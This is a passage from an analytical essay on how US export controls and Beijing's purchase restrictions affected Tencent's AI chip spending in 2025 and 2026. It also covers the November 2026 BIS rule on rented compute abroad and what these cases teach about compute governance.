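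Tencent may have held back because it doubted the returns, and that explanation is harder to dismiss. In the third quarter it spent 19.2 billion yuan buying back its own shares, nearly 50% more than it booked in capex. This could mean that it expected low returns from more chips, or that it could not get the chips and so returned the money to shareholders. It still ended the quarter with 102 billion yuan in cash net of debt. Management denied that it had become less willing to invest. Tencent's later spending supports the denial, since capex payments reached 59.3 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to AlphaSense's *Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings* (2026).

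ByteDance's case also suggests that companies had some choice. It faced the same US rules, but Liu reported that it was the largest Chinese buyer of Nvidia chips in 2025. Tencent may have wanted fewer chips, or been less willing to pay for them or take risks to get them.

### Beijing's part in the shortage

The most serious rival explanation is that the Chinese government kept the chips out. It ordered companies to suspend purchases in August 2025, soon after Washington had agreed to license the H20 again. On the November call, Tencent's executives spoke only of chip availability and the supply chain, and blamed neither government. Reuters itself made the link to American export rules in its coverage. A Chinese company would have good reason not to criticise Beijing in front of investors.

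Tencent's foreign operations don't settle whether the American controls bind. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reported that the company was using A100s and H100s in its cloud and games businesses abroad, while the supply of chips limited its growth on the mainland. American export rules and Chinese import restrictions both made it harder to bring chips into mainland China, so either could have caused the shortage there. Feith believes that a gap in the American rules had allowed Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries to buy even Blackwell chips since May 2025. BIS stated a year later that such sales needed a licence.

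Analysts disagree about why Beijing would turn away chips that its companies wanted. McGuire thinks the refusal was almost certainly a tactic to negotiate for better chips, because China was too short of compute to reject H20s on their merits. If so, the American controls were still the underlying cause of the refusal, since without them Beijing would have had nothing to bargain over. Feith allows for other motives. Some officials may want to force Chinese developers to rely on Huawei, and others may think that companies can get better chips through smuggling or foreign data centres.

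Beijing's later conduct somewhat supports the idea that it wants to protect Huawei. Feith noted that none of the much faster H200s had reached China by April 2026, months after Washington approved sales. When some arrived that summer, Beijing reportedly wanted companies to keep them outside the mainland. But Beijing could also have been holding out for Blackwells, so McGuire's explanation remains possible.

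### How much of the shortfall to blame on US rules

The dates allow a rough estimate of each government's part in the shortfall. If the target was 13% of revenue, Tencent exceeded it by 4.1 billion yuan in the first quarter, then fell short by 4.9 billion in the second, 12.1 billion in the third and 5.6 billion in the fourth, leaving a net shortfall of 18.5 billion for the year. In the second quarter, the US licence requirement was in force and Beijing had not yet told companies to stop buying. Both governments interfered during the third. By the fourth, Washington was willing to license H20s, and Beijing's instruction was the more immediate obstacle.

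If the US was responsible only for the second quarter's shortfall, it accounts for about 22% of the combined shortfall in those three quarters. If it was also responsible for all of the third quarter's, its share rises to 75%. This range is rough, because servers arrive months after a company orders them and large purchases are uneven anyway. The true share could also fall outside it. The share would be close to 100% if Beijing refused H20s only to win access to better chips, and below 22% if Tencent had planned to slow down after its heavy buying in the winter.

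Even the entire $2.6 billion shortfall accounts for very little of the spending gap that McGuire wants to explain. Allen told the Senate that five American companies were expected to invest more than $450 billion in AI in 2026. Tencent's original target for 2025, announced while H20s were freely on sale, was about $14 billion for all capex. The controls may have had a larger effect on the target itself, because the H20 was poor value for training and Tencent could not legally import anything better. But Tencent has not said how much it would have spent if it had been allowed to buy any Nvidia chip.

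## The 2026 evidence: a spending surge, the rule on rented chips, and lessons for compute governance

Tencent's capex in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than in the whole of 2025. It reached 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), up 527% on a year earlier, according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). That was 39% of revenue. The year before, Tencent had missed its target of a percentage in the "low teens". Tencent published the figures on 18 November, two days after BIS issued a rule on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. On the earnings call, Lau warned that the next Hunyuan model would take longer.

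Both sides can cite the surge in spending. It may mean that Tencent found plenty of chips despite the controls. But spending jumped once supply improved, which may confirm that a shortage held it down in 2025. How well the surge supports either reading depends largely on what Tencent bought.

### What the money bought

Tencent has not published a breakdown of its spending, but it has named Chinese chips as one item. In May its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said spending would rise sharply in the second half of the year because Chinese chipmakers could deliver more chips "month by month", according to The Decoder's *Tencent plans to ramp up AI spending* (2026). The Decoder doubted this because Bloomberg had just described lasting shortages of chips, circuit boards and optical parts. In November Mitchell said Tencent was still adding capacity through the Chinese supply chain, according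 to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

Licensed Nvidia chips can explain only a small part of the surge. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of them to all its Chinese customers combined in the quarter before it stopped shipping. If Tencent had bought every one, the total would have equaled about a fifth of its capex.

Higher prices accounted for another part of the spending. Lau said equipment was expensive in 2026 and would stay so in 2027, before becoming much cheaper in 2028. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market shortly before the new rule, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

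Tencent also paid for a great deal of compute that does not appear in capex. The Chinese technology commentator 卫夕指北 (2026) noted in *小微日活3000万* that Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was minus 69.1 billion yuan. Without prepayments for compute, it would have been plus 16.9 billion. Tencent therefore prepaid 86 billion yuan for compute in three months, more than the 65.1 billion it paid for capex. According to 卫夕指北, Tencent counts these prepayments as operating cash flow. Some were probably for rented chips abroad, because Mitchell said Tencent was leaving some prepaid contracts as a result of "recent changes".

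All this makes capex a poor measure of compute. If prices rose by half and Tencent switched to chips that do 60% as much work for the same money, spending 6.3 times as much would buy only 2.5 times as much compute. Capex can also understate compute, since a company can prepay to rent a large cluster without adding anything to capex.

The 527% figure is also measured from an unusually low base, the worst quarter of the 2025 shortage. Capex was 2.2 times its level in the last quarter of 2024, when Tencent was buying heavily. Capex payments, which lag deliveries, rose by 226% over the year, according to DoNews' *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革* (2026).

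### Supply or demand

The spending surge weakens one explanation of the 2025 shortfall, that Tencent doubted AI would be profitable. In the third quarter of 2025, Tencent spent more on buying back its own shares than on capex. A year later, it had cut buybacks to about HK$7 billion a quarter, and its borrowings had grown since January from 251 billion yuan to 380 billion. It went from 146.9 billion yuan of net cash in March to 13.7 billion of net debt in September.

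But demand had changed too. In March 2026 Tencent launched WorkBuddy, an AI assistant for office work, which by November had more than 10 million daily users and processed over 100 trillion tokens a day. Tencent's willingness to borrow for chips in 2026 is therefore only moderate evidence that it wanted many more in 2025.

The cloud business gives a clearer sign that the shortage eased. Cloud revenue grew by 35% in the third quarter, compared with 21% in the second, and revenue from renting out AI chips rose by more than 30% in a single quarter. In August, Tencent's managers said they could resell their prepaid compute at a profit of over 30% but would not. By November, they were allocating more of it to outside customers. Those customers had been the first to go short in 2025, so this suggests Tencent's own teams had enough chips for inference.

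Better software increased the number of tokens a fixed set of chips could produce, which Mitchell said had risen enormously within months. Tencent also released Hy4 Flash, a small model that costs 95% less than the full Hy4, and its executives said Chinese chips could run it efficiently. The case that the controls fail is therefore stronger for inference in 2026 than in 2025, but the evidence on training suggests that they work.

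### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not legally import. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule leaves most of that position in place and controls the chips in the data centre instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Tencent subsidiary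 in Singapore would count.

Data centres that already provide this much must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face limits on future chip exports. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever uses them, because BIS thinks buyers there may pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt.

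An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

That is less than 0.3% of the size of Colossus in late 2025. The table shows how long a cluster at the threshold would take to train Hunyuan-Large, Tencent's 2024 model, and to complete a run ten times as large. The times are again based on chips reaching 40% of their peak speed. For comparison, the table includes the roughly 10,000 H200s that Tencent had reportedly received by August, which calculate as fast as H100s.

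| Cluster | Hunyuan-Large | A run ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 135 days | 3.7 years |
| 10,000 H200s | 10 days | 102 days |

A developer can't easily escape the limit by spreading a training run over several sites, because the rule counts data centres together if they are "linked" to share work as a single system. Inference is easier to divide, since each site can answer its own users. A Chinese company could in principle rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres and serve customers from all of them. Restricting training more than inference fits the rule's stated purpose, which *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes as undermining the use of American chips to train advanced models.

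Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. Ten days after BIS issued it, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that chip sellers were refusing to supply specialist cloud companies if any of their capacity went to Chinese firms. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

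### What Tencent rents abroad

Tencent has not said how many chips it rents or where. The *Financial Times* reported in late 2025 that Tencent had access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Japan through a local company, Datasection. Japan is not one of the five added countries, but the limit on serving Chinese companies applies in every country.

Tencent's reaction to the rule suggests that foreign chips mattered for training. Lau said that Chinese companies now had less advanced compute available whether they rented it abroad or built it there. If Tencent had trained its models entirely on chips in China, the rule would have given it little reason to expect a delay. But Nvidia's halt in licensed shipments, announced the day before the call, could also explain the expected delay.

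Tencent's latest model, Hy4, ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, a public leaderboard, when it was released, according to iFeng's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026). If Tencent trained Hy4 on rented Nvidia chips, the model shows how much the old rules on renting allowed, but it is weak evidence of how well Tencent could do without those chips.

### A forecast of delay

On the November call, Lau described the restrictions as "unfortunate" and said they set everyone in China back. He said training would suffer and the next version of Hunyuan might take longer in the short term. Mitchell expected no effect on the cloud business, which mainly runs inference and could do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. In the long run, Lau said, all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips, and supply would catch up.

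These were forecasts made before the rule took effect. They can be checked against Tencent's release pace in 2026, when the company says it released a major version of Hunyuan about every two months. It released a preview of Hy3 in late April, the finished Hy3 in July, a preview of Hy4 on 28 August and the finished Hy4 on 4 November. New generations came about four months apart. At that pace, a preview of Hy5 would appear around the end of December, which is also when investors had expected the new generation, according to 卫夕指北. A delay would therefore not have been visible by early December.

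Lau's warning deserves more weight than most remarks by executives because it was bad news for shareholders. But it also gives Tencent an excuse if Hy5 is late for some other reason. The contracts are better evidence than the warning. Mitchell said that prepayments might flow back to Tencent in some quarters, and any refunds will appear in its accounts.

Other Chinese companies responded differently to the same rule. Z.AI, a smaller developer, has also delayed a model, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said it was too early to know the effect on its Qwen models, but expected cloud growth to slow to between 30% and 45% before recovering by 2028. Tencent, by contrast, expected the rule to slow its training but not affect its cloud business. One company's statements are therefore not a reliable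 guide to the whole industry.

### Can Chinese chips replace Nvidia's for training?

Wu was more confident than Lau about training. He said chips from T-Head, Alibaba's own chip division, could already support the training of very large models. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so he had a reason to praise its chips. He did not expect T-Head's production to grow substantially until 2027 or 2028.

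Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, took the opposite view in the Bloomberg programme that EconoTimes summarised. Sun said Chinese chips could handle some inference, but training the best models still required the most advanced processors. Sun expected the gap to widen as American companies installed newer Nvidia chips, though DeepSeek had already used Huawei chips for some of its training.

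Chinese chipmakers have as much of a problem with quantity as with quality. McGuire's forecast implies that Huawei would make less than 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A researcher on the same programme estimated that China had about 10% of the world's installed AI compute and the United States about 70%. The researcher attributed roughly a third of China's share to Chinese-made chips, another third to legal imports, and the rest to smuggling. On those figures, Chinese-made chips provide a little over 3% of the world's AI compute, and would have to provide three times as much to replace the foreign chips already in China.

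Tencent doesn't need a complete replacement, however. Using Chinese chips for inference frees Nvidia chips for training. If Tencent could use its 10,000 H200s to train one model, it could finish a run ten times the size of Hunyuan-Large's in a little over three months. That would be slow by 2026 standards, but Tencent could still train new models, so Lau's forecast of a delay is believable, though a forecast of a standstill would not be.

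### Do the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Lau also predicted that the controls would "speed up" the development of Chinese chips. Ganglani links this prediction to an October commentary for Fortune, in which Rakesh Kumar argued more broadly that the controls had failed. Lau's prediction is plausible, because when Tencent can't buy or rent Nvidia's chips, it has to order Chinese ones, even if they are worse. The orders give Chinese chipmakers money to expand, and Tencent's engineers have to write software for the new chips, which makes the chips more useful to the next buyer.

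Some events in 2026 fit this account. Tencent bought more Chinese chips as deliveries grew, and Wu said Alibaba was progressing faster than it had expected with domestic computing power. But the Chinese government had also recently required companies to buy Chinese AI hardware, according to The Decoder, so Tencent would have had to buy some of those chips even if Washington had allowed every sale.

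Allen's reply that wanting chips does not produce them is still a good argument. If factories can already sell everything they make, extra demand mostly raises prices until they can expand, and the US restricts the machines they need to do so. Tencent's complaint about expensive equipment is consistent with this. Over several years, higher prices should attract investment, so Lau may be right about the long run.

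Even so, faster growth would not by itself make the controls self-defeating. Someone who wants to slow Chinese AI has to compare the chips China gains with those it loses, and consider when each happens. Wu expected many more T-Head chips only in 2027 or 2028, and Lau gave no date for domestic supply to catch up. If the next two years of AI development matter most, as many supporters of the controls believe, China's gains could come too late to make up for the loss. A stronger Chinese chip industry is a much greater drawback if the competition lasts for decades.

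### Lessons for compute governance

Analysts have mostly criticised the thresholds for measuring the wrong thing. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the 2022 rule overrated connection speed and underrated how much a developer could do with many weaker chips. The new threshold is better in this respect because it uses the total computing power of the chips that serve Chinese customers. But it counts only chips in the controlled categories, so a new chip designed to fall just below them, as the H20 once was, might not count.

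A fixed threshold also becomes stricter with time, because leading training runs keep growing. That suits a rule meant to preserve an American lead, but the rule could eventually cover small companies and ordinary business uses unless BIS raises the limit.

Advance notice of a ban may help companies that rent chips less than those that buy them. The US House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, and by August officials were studying how Chinese companies rented chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. In the week before the rule, Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relayed that some firms were trying to reserve capacity overseas. Buyers can stockpile chips and keep them for years, but renters may lose the chips they reserve in 90 days, as Tencent's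 abandoned contracts show.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies that can't import chips. Renting is also easier to reverse than a sale, because a government can cut off remote access but can't take back an H200 in Shenzhen. That is an argument for allowing some rental under supervision. The January policy made it easier for Tencent to own Nvidia chips in China than to install them abroad, which is hard to reconcile with this argument.

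BIS has less power over existing data centres than the deadline suggests, because the penalty it threatens is a limit on future chips. An operator that plans to expand will take this seriously, but one that already has all the chips it wants may not. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the House bill would let BIS regulate remote access itself.

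Any of these policies would be easier to judge if governments knew how much compute Chinese companies had. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be around 1.1 million H100s. That falls within Epoch AI's range for smuggled compute, but the difference between the low and high ends of that range is larger than all of Nvidia's official sales to China since 2022.

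Rented chips should be easier to count than smuggled ones, because data centre operators know who uses their machines. The new rule requires operators to investigate who owns their customers, and BIS could learn from licence applications how much compute each large site provides to Chinese companies. Those records would cover only sites above the threshold and outside China. Outsiders would still have to rely on customs data, leaks and earnings calls to count the chips in Tencent's own data centres.
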